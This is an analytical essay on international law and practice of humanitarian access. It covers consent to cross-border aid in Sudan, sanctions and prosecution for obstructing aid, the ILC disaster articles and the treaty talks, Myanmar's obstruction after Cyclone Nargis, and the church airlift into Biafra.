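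The analogy shows why it is wrong for a government to refuse food on behalf of people who want it. Matyas, though, presents it as a justification *de lege ferenda*, an argument about what the law should become. It also leaves much unresolved. The people in a besieged town have not appointed the armed group as their agent either, and a railway company looking after a horse, unlike a cross-border aid operation, does not have to cross a hostile border.

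### Sudan and the Adré crossing

Sudan is the clearest current test of these views. The Rapid Support Forces (RSF) held the Sudanese side of Adré, and on the open letter's view their agreement was enough for the UN to keep crossing after the army's ban of February 2024, but the UN stopped. A humanitarian expert quoted in Radio Dabanga's *38 aid trucks cross Sudan-Chad Adré border* said the UN could not use the crossing without the government's approval because the government had "constitutional control" of it, though not actual control.

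Security Council resolution 2736 of June 2024 called on all parties to reopen the Adré border crossing, but Russia insisted on wording that made the reopening subject to the Sudanese authorities' prior agreement. In Syria, by contrast, the Council had removed the need for government consent.

The defences of necessity and countermeasures would have been hard to use at Adré. The closure was probably arbitrary and the hunger was severe, but the army had left Tine open. A foreign state that pleaded necessity would have had to show that Tine was no real alternative, and the evidence for that was quite strong because so few trucks got through there. But Darfur needed a permanent truck route, which is the kind of operation that necessity is least likely to cover. Countermeasures would have suited a long operation better, but a state would have had to rely on a contested theory about third parties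 and rebut the army's claim that the crossing was carrying arms to the RSF.

The army relented in August 2024, but gave permission for only three months. It renewed the permission that November and again in February 2025, according to Sudan Tribune's *Sudan extends aid corridor to Chad for three months* (2025). Further renewals have followed, the latest lasting until the end of 2026. Short permissions suit the government because it can ask for something each time one is due to expire. On 16 October 2026 Sudan's ambassador told the Security Council that the country would keep working with the UN to complete the monitoring arrangements and guarantee access in line with national law, as allAfrica's *Soudan* (2026) reported.

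The UN has gained a lot by being patient. UN relief chief Tom Fletcher told the Council in August 2026 that the Adré crossing had enabled agencies to reach "millions across Darfur" and that there had been "real, sustained progress" in reducing bureaucratic obstacles. He thanked the Sudanese authorities and Chad for keeping the crossing open. But each time the UN requests a renewal or expresses thanks, it makes it harder to argue later that it never needed permission.

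Relying on the RSF's consent alone would have caused other problems. ACAPS's *Analysis of humanitarian access in the Darfur and Kordofan regions* (2026) reports that the army, the RSF and their allies each impose separate rules on aid agencies, including registration requirements. Permission from one side also does not protect a convoy from the other. In December 2025 the RSF accused the army of bombing a gate at the Adré crossing with a drone, according to allAfrica's *Air Strikes Threaten to Close a Vital Crossing Between Sudan and Chad*. On 3 October 2026 a drone hit two trucks carrying food for the World Food Programme and killed a driver. The trucks had clear humanitarian markings and every permit they needed, according to DiCarlo's *Remarks by USG DiCarlo to the Security Council on Sudan*. She did not identify who had launched the drone, but said that the RSF and an allied rebel movement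 had been attacking the area.

### Penalties for obstruction

Outsiders who cannot enter may still be able to punish those who keep the aid out. The Security Council can impose targeted sanctions, such as travel bans and asset freezes. By 2015 it had made obstructing aid a ground for such sanctions in Somalia, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, the Central African Republic, South Sudan and Yemen.

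The Security Council had rarely used this power by the time the OCHA guidance appeared in 2016. The guidance names only two targets, Al-Shabaab, the Islamist armed group in Somalia, and a militia commander in the Central African Republic. Neither was an official who had refused a permit, and in both cases the Council's reasons mainly concerned violence or theft, such as kidnapping aid workers and looting supplies.

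Individuals can also face prosecution at the International Criminal Court, whose statute includes the war crime of starving civilians. In November 2024 the court issued arrest warrants for Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, and its former defence minister, Yoav Gallant, on charges that included this crime.

The Rome Statute of the International Criminal Court originally made starving civilians a war crime only in wars between states. Akande and Gillard saw strong arguments that customary law also makes it a crime in civil wars, and in December 2019 the court's members voted to add the civil-war crime to the statute. The amendment binds only states that ratify it. Sudan has never joined the court, which has jurisdiction over Darfur because the Security Council referred the situation there in 2005. It is unclear whether prosecutors could use the amendment against a Sudanese commander.

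Prosecutors could instead charge extermination, a crime against humanity that applies in any kind of war and in peacetime. It covers depriving people of food and medicine to destroy part of a population, but only as part of a widespread or systematic attack on civilians. Extermination is therefore much harder to prove than an arbitrary refusal. Even for the war crime of starvation, prosecutors must show that the accused meant to starve civilians, and an official who had closed the Adré crossing could point out that he had left Tine open.

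## The duty to seek and accept help after a disaster

The Geneva Conventions and their Protocols apply only in armed conflict, so a host government that turns away rescue teams after a peacetime earthquake does not breach them. No general treaty covers that case. States have instead adopted General Assembly resolutions, voluntary guidelines, many bilateral mutual-aid agreements, a few regional treaties, and some global treaties on narrow subjects such as nuclear accidents and emergency telecommunications. In October 2023 Jamaica, speaking for the Caribbean Community, called the field "encumbered by a plethora of international instruments", according to the United Nations' *Sixth Committee Speakers Debate Codifying Draft Articles on Protecting Persons*.

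The wartime rules restrain armies that gain something by keeping food from civilians. After a flood, a government usually wants its people fed, which may be why states saw less need to bind themselves to accept aid after disasters. But governments also refuse such aid, out of pride or distrust of foreigners. Oddly, the law gives a government a clearer duty to accept surgical supplies for a town it is besieging than for one flattened by an earthquake. The International Court of Justice suggested the opposite priority in the Corfu Channel case of 1949, when it described elementary considerations of humanity as "even more exacting in peace than in war".

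Human rights law fills part of the gap, and an emergency does not suspend the right to life. According to the UN committee that monitors economic and social rights, a government that blames hunger on a lack of resources must prove that the shortage is beyond its control and that it sought international support without success. The committee's comments are not binding, however, and a government reluctant to accept aid can cite the treaty they interpret, which refers to international cooperation "based on free consent".

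### The 2016 articles

In 2016 the International Law Commission finished nine years of work on eighteen draft articles on the protection of persons in the event of disasters. They are not binding, but states are now negotiating a treaty based on them. The articles define a disaster as a calamitous event, natural or human-made, that seriously disrupts the functioning of society by causing widespread loss of life, great suffering, mass displacement or large-scale damage.

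Article 10 requires a government to protect disaster survivors and provide relief, and gives it the primary role in directing and supervising that relief. Under article 11, it must also seek outside help "to the extent that" the disaster "manifestly exceeds its national response capacity". If an earthquake destroys two cities in a country with full grain stores but few teams trained to rescue people from collapsed buildings, the government must seek rescue teams from abroad but need not seek food. It should not wait until its own teams are exhausted, because the Commission's commentary extends the duty to disasters that appear likely to exceed a state's capacity.

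The government judges whether the disaster has passed this threshold. The Commission reasons that the government is normally best placed to know how bad the damage is and what it can cope with, but requires it to judge in good faith. The articles do not create a court or panel to review that judgment.

The Commission deliberately wrote "seek" rather than "request". If a government requested help and another state agreed to send it, the first government might appear to have consented already. Seeking help only starts a negotiation, and the government may choose whom to approach. A government could meet its duty under article 11 and still turn down the teams that offer help.

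Article 12 lets other states, the UN and relief organisations offer help without waiting for an appeal, but they have no duty to give it. If the government asks one of them for help directly, that state or organisation must consider the request and reply quickly.

Under Article 13, outside help requires the government's consent, which it may not withhold arbitrarily, and the government must announce its decision on an offer "in a timely manner" whenever possible. Timing matters more after a disaster than in most wars because rescuers find few people alive under rubble after the first several days. Taking a week to answer an offer of search dogs therefore has much the same effect as refusing it. But the article sets no deadline, and "whenever possible" allows for cases where the disaster has left the responsible ministry unable to reply.

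The articles also do not define "arbitrarily". The wartime test is the obvious model, but its most important ground for refusal, military necessity, mostly does not apply in peacetime. A government would still have good reason to refuse an incompetent team.

Article 14 lets the government set conditions on aid. These must comply with international law and the country's own law, and take account of survivors' needs. The government also has to indicate what kind of help it wants and how much. Article 17 lets either side end the aid at any time after giving notice, and requires them to consult on how to do so.

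A state that controls foreign territory has the same duties there, because the articles' definition of an "affected state" includes it. Humanitarian law takes precedence over the articles where it governs the response, so an earthquake during a war can fall under both sets of rules.

### Visas, customs and medical licences

Most governments hit by a major disaster accept help, but problems arise when it reaches the country. Rescuers arrive without visas, customs officers hold satellite phones and trucks until duty is paid, and a foreign surgeon who operates may be practising illegally. Few countries write their immigration or medical licensing laws to allow for disasters.

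In 2007 states and the Red Cross and Red Crescent adopted voluntary guidelines on international disaster relief. The IFRC, the federation of national Red Cross and Red Crescent societies, promotes them under a disaster law mandate from the movement's international conference, which includes governments. The guidelines advise each state to change its law before a disaster so that it can waive or speed up visas, exempt relief goods from duty and temporarily recognise foreign doctors' qualifications. In return, those who bring aid should respect local law and meet minimum standards. The guidelines also say that a government whose capacity is exceeded "should" seek help, which is weaker than the duty in article 11.

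These changes are still far from universal. Lagdameo (2024), in *Oral report of the Chair of the Working Group*, summarised a UN discussion of the 2016 articles. Some delegations were wary of Article 15, which would require governments to ease the same bottlenecks, because their states might have to amend domestic regulations and controls. The United Kingdom has since proposed adding professional qualifications and medical licensing to the article's list, arguing that disaster-prone states should have plans to let foreign medics practise.

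The number of states that have passed such laws does not show whether aid now arrives faster. A visa waiver has little effect if border guards do not know about it, and clearance times after different disasters are hard to compare because the volume of aid and the damage to airports vary so much.

The Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) went further in 2005, when its members signed a binding agreement on disaster management. It commits them to ease the entry of one another's relief staff and equipment, and gives the receiving state "overall direction, control, co-ordination and supervision" of the aid on its territory. However, a member that needs help "may" request it but does not have to, and no aid can enter without its consent. The agreement was not yet in force when Cyclone Nargis struck Myanmar in 2008, and even if it had been, it would not have obliged the military government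 to request help.

### Objections to a duty to ask

Many governments say that seeking help is a right and that article 11 wrongly turns it into an obligation. Brazil's *Protection of Persons in the Event of Disasters* (2025), a set of proposals for the treaty, argues that the duty has no basis in customary law. The government also fears that a duty to seek help would encourage others to claim a right to provide it.

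Equatorial Guinea's delegate said in the 2023 debate that politicised humanitarian aid had made crises in Africa worse and destabilised the countries that received it. Lagdameo reports the view that article 13 drew on the responsibility to protect and could be used to justify armed intervention.

Other governments object that nobody can say when a refusal is arbitrary. China argues this at length in its *Proposed amendments to the draft articles on the protection of persons*, noting that the Commission gave no criteria and warning that states could use the rule to interfere in one another's affairs. China accepts that the wartime ban on arbitrary refusal is "increasingly gaining international recognition" but doubts that it carries over to natural disasters. This doubt is legally reasonable, since the wartime ban comes partly from treaty wording with no peacetime equivalent. It is much less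 persuasive as policy, because a government at war has more reasons to keep foreigners out than a government dealing with a flood.

Critics also call the duty unfair because a poor country in the path of cyclones would have to ask for help, while rich countries could turn down the request after giving it "due consideration". Several delegations proposed a matching ban on arbitrarily withholding aid. Iran and Syria wanted the articles to address sanctions, which Syria blamed for weakening its response to the February 2023 earthquake. The complaint is fair, but it supports placing more duties on donors rather than leaving a government free not to ask for help when people are trapped under rubble.

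In the 2024 discussion, some supporters of the articles responded to the fear of intervention by pointing out that article 13 forbids arbitrary refusal of aid but does not give anyone else a right to deliver it. The bans on using force and on interfering in a state's internal affairs still apply when a government cannot cope.

Even if nobody can enforce the duty, it would mainly shift the burden of explanation from critics to the government. If a government merely "may" seek help, it doesn't have to defend its silence after an earthquake, and critics have to show that it broke some other rule. Under a duty to seek help, the government must be able to say why its own capacity was enough. One delegation wanted to go further for refusals, arguing that there should be "a strong inference" that a government acted arbitrarily if it turned down an offer that met the articles' terms when no other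 help was available.

The shift in the burden would probably matter more after disasters than in wars, where so much is secret. Foreign experts can measure an earthquake's strength, see collapsed districts in satellite images, and count the rescue teams a country has registered, so others could partly check a government's claim that it was coping. But the burden matters little to a government that does not care what others think of its explanation, and the articles contain nothing else that could be used against such a government.

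### The treaty negotiations

In December 2024 the General Assembly decided to conclude a binding treaty, based on the Commission's articles, by the end of 2027. A UN working group met in April 2026 to prepare a consolidated text of the 2016 articles and the amendments governments have proposed. By June it had 45 submissions to draw on, according to the Platform on Disaster Displacement, PDD (2026), a group of states concerned with people displaced by disasters. According to a United Nations list, the United States sent in its proposals only after a preparatory committee met around the start of September.

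The negotiating conference will run from 25 January to 12 February 2027, with two more weeks in August if states need them, according to the United Nations page *Sixth Committee (Legal)*. The committee, which is the General Assembly's legal committee, debated the treaty again in mid-October 2026. The conference was to be held in Manila, but by September the United Nations had announced that it would move, without naming a new location.

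As of late 2026, there is no agreed treaty text on consent. Article 13 is still the starting point, and the proposals would change it in opposite directions.

| Issue | International Law Commission, 2016 | United Kingdom | Brazil | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seeking help when capacity is manifestly exceeded | A duty | Keep the duty | Delete the article | The state "may" seek help and decides for itself whether the threshold is met |
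| Arbitrary refusal | Forbidden | Forbidden, and a late reply may count as one | Delete the ban; the state gives "due consideration" to its duty to protect people | Delete the ban |
| Conditions on aid | Must comply with international and national law | Must also not be arbitrary | Delete the requirement to comply with international law | No change proposed |
| Disasters during a war | Covered where humanitarian law does not govern the response | Covered, though a war is not in itself a disaster | No change proposed | Exclude armed conflict and related situations |

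All of these versions still require the government's consent. Brazil would add that a state has a right to accept or refuse any offer, and would define outside help as aid that the government has both requested and consented to. The British amendments mainly cover what happens after consent. They borrow the wartime duty to "allow and facilitate" rapid passage, and would bar a government from arbitrarily cutting off aid during a disaster. The ban on arbitrary conditions is aimed at governments that try to keep aid from particular regions, migrants or minorities. According to China's submission, Britain had once doubted that anyone could tell when a refusal was arbitrary.

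Some delegations have asked what should happen when nobody can give consent, for example because the government has collapsed. One suggestion in 2024 was that the Security Council authorise relief if the disaster left the state unable to consent. In the October 2025 debate, one speaker wanted the treaty to contemplate aid without consent, according to the United Nations' *Sixth Committee (Legal)*, a summary of that year's session. Most delegations stressed that consent must remain a requirement, so a treaty without that requirement looks very unlikely.

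The ban on arbitrary refusal is more likely to survive, but it could still be lost. The General Assembly has stressed the importance of consensus on the final result, which gives states that oppose the ban considerable leverage. It also called for a binding treaty "without prejudice to the legal effects of any particular provisions", which leaves room for articles that encourage states to act without obliging them to. Brazil's wording could attract states looking for a compromise, since it would still tie a refusal to the government's duty to protect its people. But a government could much more easily claim to have given that duty due consideration than show that its refusal was not arbitrary.

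## Cyclone Nargis: relief obstructed, then negotiated

The generals who ruled Myanmar in 2008 had no treaty duty to seek foreign help after a disaster. When Cyclone Nargis struck that May, they kept most foreign relief workers away from the survivors for three weeks before letting them in. France had wanted the UN Security Council to impose aid, and Western warships had waited offshore with supplies, but nobody delivered aid by force.

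The cyclone came ashore on 2 May in the Ayeyarwady (Irrawaddy) delta, a low-lying rice-growing region, and hit Yangon, the largest city, early the next morning. A storm surge more than three metres high swept away whole villages. The official count was 84,537 dead and 53,836 missing, and the storm severely affected some 2.4 million people. These figures come from the Post-Nargis Joint Assessment, a survey published that July by the Tripartite Core Group, which the government, the UN and ASEAN had formed to coordinate relief.

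### Three weeks in May

The government indicated on 4 May that it would accept foreign help and confirmed this the next day. But it wanted other governments to support its own relief effort, not an international one, according to Humanitarian Practice Network's *Negotiating humanitarian access to cyclone-affected areas of Myanmar*, a review by two UN staff members. The government did nothing to speed up visas or relax the rules on the permits that foreigners needed to leave Yangon. Aid agencies' Burmese staff could travel, but few had worked in a large disaster.

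On 9 May the World Food Programme suspended its flights because officials had tried to take over its food. Later that day it won the right to distribute the food itself, according to Human Rights Watch's *I Want to Help My Own People* (2010), which draws on interviews with 135 survivors, aid workers, officials and journalists. The government also deported a search-and-rescue team from Qatar. On 10 May it went ahead with a referendum on a new constitution and reported that 92 percent had voted in favour. On 13 May soldiers set up checkpoints on most roads out of Yangon to screen foreigners heading for the delta.

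The government was more willing to admit Asian relief workers. *Cyclone Nargis and the Responsibility to Protect* (2008), a briefing published by the Asia-Pacific Centre for the Responsibility to Protect on 16 May, reported that the government had agreed to admit 160 experts from Bangladesh, China, India and Thailand. An American disaster team waited in Bangkok for weeks.

American, French and British naval ships gathered off the coast. On 12 May an American admiral flew to Yangon and offered helicopters that could move about 110 tonnes of supplies a day and would leave the country every evening. The officials he met said only their leaders could decide. The generals eventually allowed 185 American aid flights into Yangon airport, but no deliveries from ships. The French ship *Mistral* arrived on 17 May with 1,000 tonnes of supplies and later unloaded them in Thailand for planes to carry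 into Myanmar. The USS *Essex* and its support ships left on 4 June after 15 failed attempts to get permission.

Senior General Than Shwe, the head of the government, refused to take phone calls from the UN Secretary-General, Ban Ki-moon. On 19 May ASEAN's foreign ministers proposed that their organisation coordinate the foreign aid. Ban flew in and met Than Shwe on 23 May, and the general promised to let international relief workers into the delta. Two days later, delegations from 51 countries attended a donor conference in Yangon, where the parties agreed to set up the Tripartite Core Group, with three members each from ASEAN, the UN and the government.

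The promise had little effect at first. The government did not let UN agencies bring in helicopters until early June, and checkpoints still turned back some Western staff. By mid-June the government had issued about 195 visas to UN staff, according to Scoop's *Aid Workers Need More Sustained Access In Burma* (2008). Between June and early September it issued more than 1,000 visas to aid workers. Refugees International (2008) interviewed staff from over forty organisations in the country, and all reported that they could reach any part of the delta they asked to visit.

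The number of survivors who had received aid is harder to establish.

| Date in 2008 | Reported reach | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| 13 May | Less than a third of those affected had received help | OCHA, quoted by the Asia-Pacific Centre for the Responsibility to Protect |
| Mid-May | Slightly more than half of the 2.4 million had received some aid | Human Rights Watch |
| End of May | About two-thirds had received some aid | UN estimate, quoted by Human Rights Watch |
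| 30 June | 676,000 people had received food from the relief operation; 924,000 needed it regularly until the harvest | Tripartite Core Group |

Villages that received "some aid" could have received very little. In one village in Pyapon township, the storm destroyed all 100 houses, and an army helicopter dropped bottled water and biscuits ten days later. The village chief told Human Rights Watch that no effective outside help came for nearly two months. Villagers dug in the sand for water and drank it even though it was salty. The village was not on the World Food Programme's lists, or even on the township map.

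### Kouchner's proposal

On 7 May the French foreign minister, Bernard Kouchner, a founder of Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF), said France was seeking a Security Council resolution that "authorises the delivery" of aid and "imposes this on the Burmese government". He based this on the responsibility to protect, a principle UN members had accepted in 2005. They agreed that every state must protect its people from genocide, war crimes, ethnic cleansing and crimes against humanity. They also said they were ready to act through the Security Council, by force if necessary, if peaceful means were inadequate and a government was "manifestly failing" to protect its people.

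France's formal requests were much milder. It asked for a briefing from the UN's relief chief, John Holmes, and a Council statement calling for access. *Testing Boundaries* (Junk 2015) reports that the Council allowed the briefing but rejected the statement, whereas the Humanitarian Practice Network review reports that members refused both. China, Russia and South Africa argued that the cyclone was not the Council's business because it did not threaten international peace. A Chinese diplomat compared it to the 2003 heatwave, which had killed thousands of people in France without anyone bringing it to the Council. Britain's UN ambassador also said that the responsibility to protect did not cover natural disasters, although his prime minister, Gordon Brown, refused to rule out air drops without permission.

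The legal case against Kouchner rests mainly on the fact that governments left natural disasters out of the "responsibility to protect" in 2005. The commission that coined the term in 2001 had included "overwhelming natural or environmental catastrophes" where a state would not or could not cope. UN members negotiated their own text for more than six months and limited it to the four crimes. Edward Luck, Ban's special adviser on the subject, called invoking the principle for the cyclone a "misapplication".

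Gareth Evans, who had co-chaired the commission, replied in a newspaper article on 12 May. He agreed that the responsibility to protect did not cover natural disasters in general. But he argued that it could apply if the generals kept help from dying people after the storm, because that might be a crime against humanity. Such crimes include inhumane acts that intentionally cause great suffering, and Evans saw "at least a prima facie case to answer".

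The Asia-Pacific Centre for the Responsibility to Protect called this argument "tenuous" because it saw no sign of the widespread or systematic attack on civilians that a crime against humanity requires. It noted that the government was letting in some aid and allowing agencies already in the delta to work. The centre promotes the responsibility to protect and feared that stretching the principle would reduce support for it in Asia, so it had a reason to prefer a narrow reading. Still, it seems right about the evidence available in mid-May. Evans's argument would fit a government that sealed off a flooded region to let its people die. But the generals seem to have cared more about control than about whether villagers survived, and it is hard to describe that indifference as an attack on them.

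In *The Burma Cyclone and the Responsibility to Protect*, Cohen (2008) sided with Evans. She thought the obstruction had caused many needless deaths and could well amount to crimes against humanity. She wanted the Council to meet, decide what to do and keep the threat of stronger action in the background, but she did not conclude that foreign troops should have gone in.

The practical objections to forced delivery were stronger than the legal ones. Because survivors were scattered across a network of waterways, much of any air drop would have landed in the water or in soldiers' hands, and the fittest survivors would have reached the rest first. Medicines and water purification kits also need people to hand them out. The government could also have retaliated by expelling the agencies already working there. In Doctors Without Borders' *Myanmar*, MSF's legal director pointed out that a forced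 operation takes a long time to prepare and does not guarantee that anyone distributes the aid.

The debate left governments more attached to the narrow reading. According to Junk, some states cited Myanmar as a model to avoid when the International Law Commission discussed its articles on disasters in 2010. He also argues that the dispute over whether the principle covered natural disasters helped the generals by drawing attention away from what they were doing.

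### Why the generals opened the delta

Some supporters of the responsibility to protect believe the threats worked. Cohen reports their view that Kouchner played the "bad cop" and so pushed the generals towards the "good cops", the UN and ASEAN. Human Rights Watch also thinks the public debate gave negotiators more room. The dates fit this view, since the French and British ships arrived on 17 and 18 May and Than Shwe gave way on 23 May. However, the generals never let a ship unload, and they seem to have relaxed about American cargo flights after the warships left. They also had little reason to expect a Security Council resolution, given China's opposition.

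The evidence for ASEAN's role is better. The government accepted an ASEAN assessment team from 9 May, when most Western specialists could not get visas. ASEAN's plan of 19 May then let the generals admit UN agencies and Western charities as part of a regional operation, which was less embarrassing than giving in to the West. The arrangement also worked, at least for problems such as visas, taxes and travel permits. But ASEAN's members could not open the delta on their own. Thailand's prime minister visited Myanmar on 14 May and failed to get the visa and travel rules eased, and it was Ban who finally obtained the promise.

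Human Rights Watch attributes the obstruction partly to the generals' "overriding obsession with security and control" before the referendum. Foreigners travelling around the delta would have been unwelcome witnesses to the vote. The government had postponed voting in 47 townships hit by the cyclone until 24 May, the day after Than Shwe made his promise. Visas and permits took longer than a day to arrive, so few additional foreigners could have seen the vote there.

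Money may have mattered as well. Donors at the 25 May conference said they would give more only if they had access and a credible survey of needs. The prime minister, Thein Sein, surprised them by announcing that the relief phase was over and rehabilitation was beginning. That would make sense if the government wanted rebuilding funds more than foreign relief workers, but it also fit the official claim that everything was under control.

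The referendum probably best explains when access opened, and ASEAN's offer probably best explains the form it took. The case that the threats mattered is weaker, but they cannot be ruled out. Only the top leadership could decide, and UN staff in the country could not reach it, so all of these explanations rely on timing and on how the generals behaved afterwards.

The Humanitarian Practice Network review concludes that it is unclear whether more or less pressure would have opened the delta sooner. The people who wrote it worked for the UN, which had chosen to negotiate, but they do not claim that negotiation was quick. They also think the generals had ordinary worries that threats would not have removed. Officials had never dealt with an international relief operation, and several asked the UN where all the foreigners would sleep.

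### What the delay cost

On 12 May Ban warned of an outbreak of disease that "could dwarf today's crisis". No such outbreak followed, and by June UN agencies and private charities agreed that there had been no second wave of deaths, according to the Lawrence Journal-World's *Myanmar survivors avoid second wave of cyclone disaster*. The government announced that the joint survey had found no deaths caused by a lack of aid, though this finding was preliminary.

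For the survey, 250 interviewers visited 291 villages in 30 townships in June, normally interviewing ten households per village, and the government did not restrict where they went. The sample was only about 2,900 households, or perhaps 14,500 people. If the delay had killed a thousand of the 2.4 million people affected, the sample would have included about six of those deaths, too few to distinguish from ordinary ones. Interviewers also could not question families with no survivors. The survey is therefore good evidence that there was no further catastrophe in the weeks after the storm, but not that the delay killed nobody.

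Medical records have a different weakness. *Are there any changes in burden and management of communicable diseases* (Myint, Kaewkungwal and colleagues, 2011) compared health ministry data from after the storm in 2008 with data from the year before. The data came from ten badly hit townships, home to about 2.8 million people before the cyclone.

| Yearly rate per 100,000 people | 2007 | 2008, after the cyclone |
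|---|---|---|
| Diarrhoea, cases | 571 | 799 |
| Diarrhoea, deaths | 0.68 | 0.06 |
| Acute respiratory infection, cases | 4,042 | 7,230 |
| Acute respiratory infection, deaths | 4.86 | 2.76 |

Recorded deaths from diarrhoea fell by more than nine-tenths just after the storm, even though it had damaged about three-quarters of the area's health facilities. Myint and colleagues suggest that health services and disease control prevented a much worse outcome. That may be partly true, since clinics gave rehydration salts to nearly all the children brought in with diarrhoea. But it is at least as likely that many deaths went unrecorded. The researchers acknowledge that the ministry's figures miss cases, and the special system for detecting outbreaks started only in June, after the worst of the delay.

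Some people died while waiting for help. Khin Mar Wai, a young woman from an isolated village in Laputta township, told Human Rights Watch that nobody brought aid there for more than a month. "Some older people and children died in front of me," she said. She and her neighbours walked and took boats for nearly two hours to beg from cars on the main road.

Hunger was much more widespread than these deaths. In early June, 55 percent of households in the worst-hit townships had food for a day or less. Only a quarter of villages had enough seed for the main rice planting in June and July. The cyclone caused most of these shortages, but an earlier relief operation would have had more time to bring food and seed.

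### Local volunteers and staff already in the country

People in Myanmar deserve much of the credit for preventing a second disaster. In the days after the storm, cars full of food and household goods filled the roads out of Yangon. Monks from across the country carried supplies to remote villages, using local monasteries as bases. By 24 June, recorded donations from Myanmar nationals had reached $11.86 million, and the joint assessment suggests that unrecorded gifts may have been worth at least as much. By the time the assessment appeared, survivors had partly rebuilt an estimated 80 percent of the damaged houses, though often with bamboo and in a smaller, flimsier form.

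Agencies with staff already in the country also did a great deal before the generals relented. MSF, Save the Children and the medical charity Merlin started moving supplies without waiting for new permission, and MSF had hundreds of Burmese employees working in the delta. They began with emergency stocks, but these soon ran low, and the staff worked for long periods without being relieved. MSF's water and sanitation specialists, whose skills were badly needed, had visas for Myanmar but no permission to travel to the delta.

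The government was suspicious of Burmese volunteers too. It handed out leaflets telling donors to go through official committees instead of giving to people along the roads, which it said lowered the nation's dignity. In 2010 Human Rights Watch counted 21 Burmese relief workers in prison for their activities after the cyclone, including the comedian Zargana.

It is unclear how much the government itself contributed. The joint assessment says the government immediately set aside 50 billion kyat, about $45 million. Human Rights Watch puts its emergency fund at 5 million kyat, one ten-thousandth of that amount. The army cleared roads, ran camps and carried supplies, and the official camps sheltered some 380,000 people at the height of the relief effort. But from late May, local authorities forced people out of camps, schools and monasteries and back to villages without adequate shelter, food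 or water. The government denied this.

### Allegations of diverted aid and forced labour

Witnesses described aid diversion at several levels. A woman in Laputta said her village head kept about a third of the foreign aid until a charity began distributing it directly. A photographer working for Human Rights Watch hid in a riverboat's engine room and saw a navy patrol take a bag of rice. At the next checkpoint, an army captain took half the cargo. Generals' names appeared on stickers covering gifts from the King of Thailand's foundation, until Thailand's prime minister raised the matter with the government.

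The government dismissed such reports as false allegations by foreign media, but promised to punish anyone caught stealing aid. Many of the thefts witnesses described were small, and some attempts failed. MSF got its rice back after one of its doctors argued with an army commander. Nobody measured how much aid went missing overall, and Human Rights Watch calls the amount unknown.

The allegations of forced labour mostly concern the months of rebuilding. *After the Storm*, by the Emergency Assistance Team, a grassroots relief group, and the Center for Public Health and Human Rights at Johns Hopkins University, includes these allegations, and Human Rights Watch also covers forced labour in the delta. The relief group's volunteers collected 103 testimonies from survivors and relief workers between August 2008 and June 2009. They were following up abuses already reported to them, so the testimonies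 are evidence that abuses took place but cannot be used to estimate how common they were.

Many aid workers had a much better impression of the government. International Crisis Group's *Burma/Myanmar After Nargis* (2008) described "unprecedented cooperation" between the government and the agencies. New Mandala's *Aid and politics after Cyclone Nargis* called international press coverage of the relief effort "regrettably misleading". These accounts and the allegations could both be true, because an agency can have good access to a village without seeing what officials do there after its staff leave.

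The improvement in access did not extend far beyond the delta. In 2010 aid workers told Human Rights Watch that access to most of the country, including the border regions where ethnic minorities live, was still much more limited than in the delta. The government had no comparable reason to open those areas, some of which it was fighting over.

### The 2025 earthquake and aid from Thailand

The army seized power again in February 2021, after a decade of partly civilian rule, and lost much of the country in the civil war that resulted. On 28 March 2025 a magnitude 7.7 earthquake struck near Mandalay and killed more than 3,700 people. The army's leader, Min Aung Hlaing, appealed for foreign help the same day, and rescue teams from China, India, Russia and Southeast Asia soon arrived.

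This was a great improvement on 2008, but it did less for people in areas held by the army's opponents. The army restricted aid to those areas and kept bombing some of them, even after it declared a temporary ceasefire on 2 April. The night before, soldiers had fired what the army described as warning shots as a Chinese Red Cross convoy approached.

Local groups have carried food, medicine and cash from Thailand into parts of south-eastern Myanmar held by ethnic armed groups. They usually have the agreement of whoever controls the area, but not the army's. In March 2024 Thailand's government used an official channel, sending supplies across the border for the Myanmar Red Cross to distribute to about 20,000 displaced people. Critics objected that the Myanmar Red Cross was too close to the army.

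After the 2021 coup, it was unclear whose consent counted as the host government's. The army ran the ministries that issued visas, but the ambassador appointed by the ousted civilian government kept Myanmar's seat at the UN for years. ASEAN again offered to deliver aid, this time as part of a peace plan agreed in April 2021. In 2008 Than Shwe had controlled the whole delta, so his promise alone could open it to aid. No general could promise as much after the coup, and aid for many of the people in greatest need also depended on the army's opponents.

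## Relief flights and clinics without permission: Biafra and Médecins Sans Frontières

From 1968 to 1970, churches defied the Nigerian government by flying large amounts of food at night into Biafra, a breakaway region that the Nigerian army had surrounded. Some of the French doctors who worked there later helped found Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF), which sent staff secretly into other wars. One of these doctors, Bernard Kouchner, went on to campaign for a right to cross borders with aid.

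### The blockade and the famine

South-eastern Nigeria declared independence as the Republic of Biafra on 30 May 1967. Nigeria had gone through two military coups the year before, and mobs and soldiers in the north had killed thousands of people from the south-east, most of them Igbo. The Nigerian government called the secession a rebellion, blockaded the region and went to war in July. About two million people had fled there from the north, and feeding them helped to use up local food stocks quickly, according to Omaka's *Mercy Angels* (2014), a history of the church airlift. Meat from the north and fish from Scandinavia stopped arriving, so children in particular went short of protein. In May 1968 Nigerian troops took Port Harcourt, Biafra's last port, and overran the areas that grew much of its food.

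Nobody counted the dead, but *Le Biafra et le mythe du nouvel ordre humanitaire*, in the University of Geneva magazine Campus, puts famine deaths at 600,000 to 700,000. The American aid agency USAID estimated in mid-1969 that as many as a million people might have died, and Omaka gives a figure of two million. *Hypertension, Diabetes and Overweight*, a medical study of people born around the time of the war, cites one to three million Igbo deaths, about a tenth of them from military violence. The highest of these estimates is more than four times the lowest, so any claim about how many lives the relief saved is very rough.

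### Night flights to Uli

The first church supplies travelled with weapons. Irish priests and the Catholic charity Caritas put food on the planes of Hank Wharton, an American who flew arms to the Biafrans, and Norwegian Protestants did the same when there was room. The Catholic and Protestant agencies later formed Joint Church Aid, which ran its own aircraft from São Tomé, a Portuguese island off the African coast, where the governor let them use the airport. The French priest Rodhain described in *SOS Nigeria Biafra* how cargo ships brought milk from the United States and dried fish from Iceland. In January 1969 the US government sold the churches four large transport planes for $4,000 each.

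The planes landed at Uli, a stretch of highway the Biafrans had widened into an airstrip. It had few lights, because they would have attracted bombers, and at first it had no room for planes to park. The churches installed beacons and radio equipment and imported aluminium planking for parking places, which raised the strip's capacity to about 35 landings a night. From November 1968 a Nigerian aircraft that crews called the "intruder" circled overhead on most nights and dropped about ten bombs per attack. Few bombs hit the runway, but some crews quit, and there were fewer flights after bad nights. Some pilots flew out of conviction, while others earned up to $1,000 a night.

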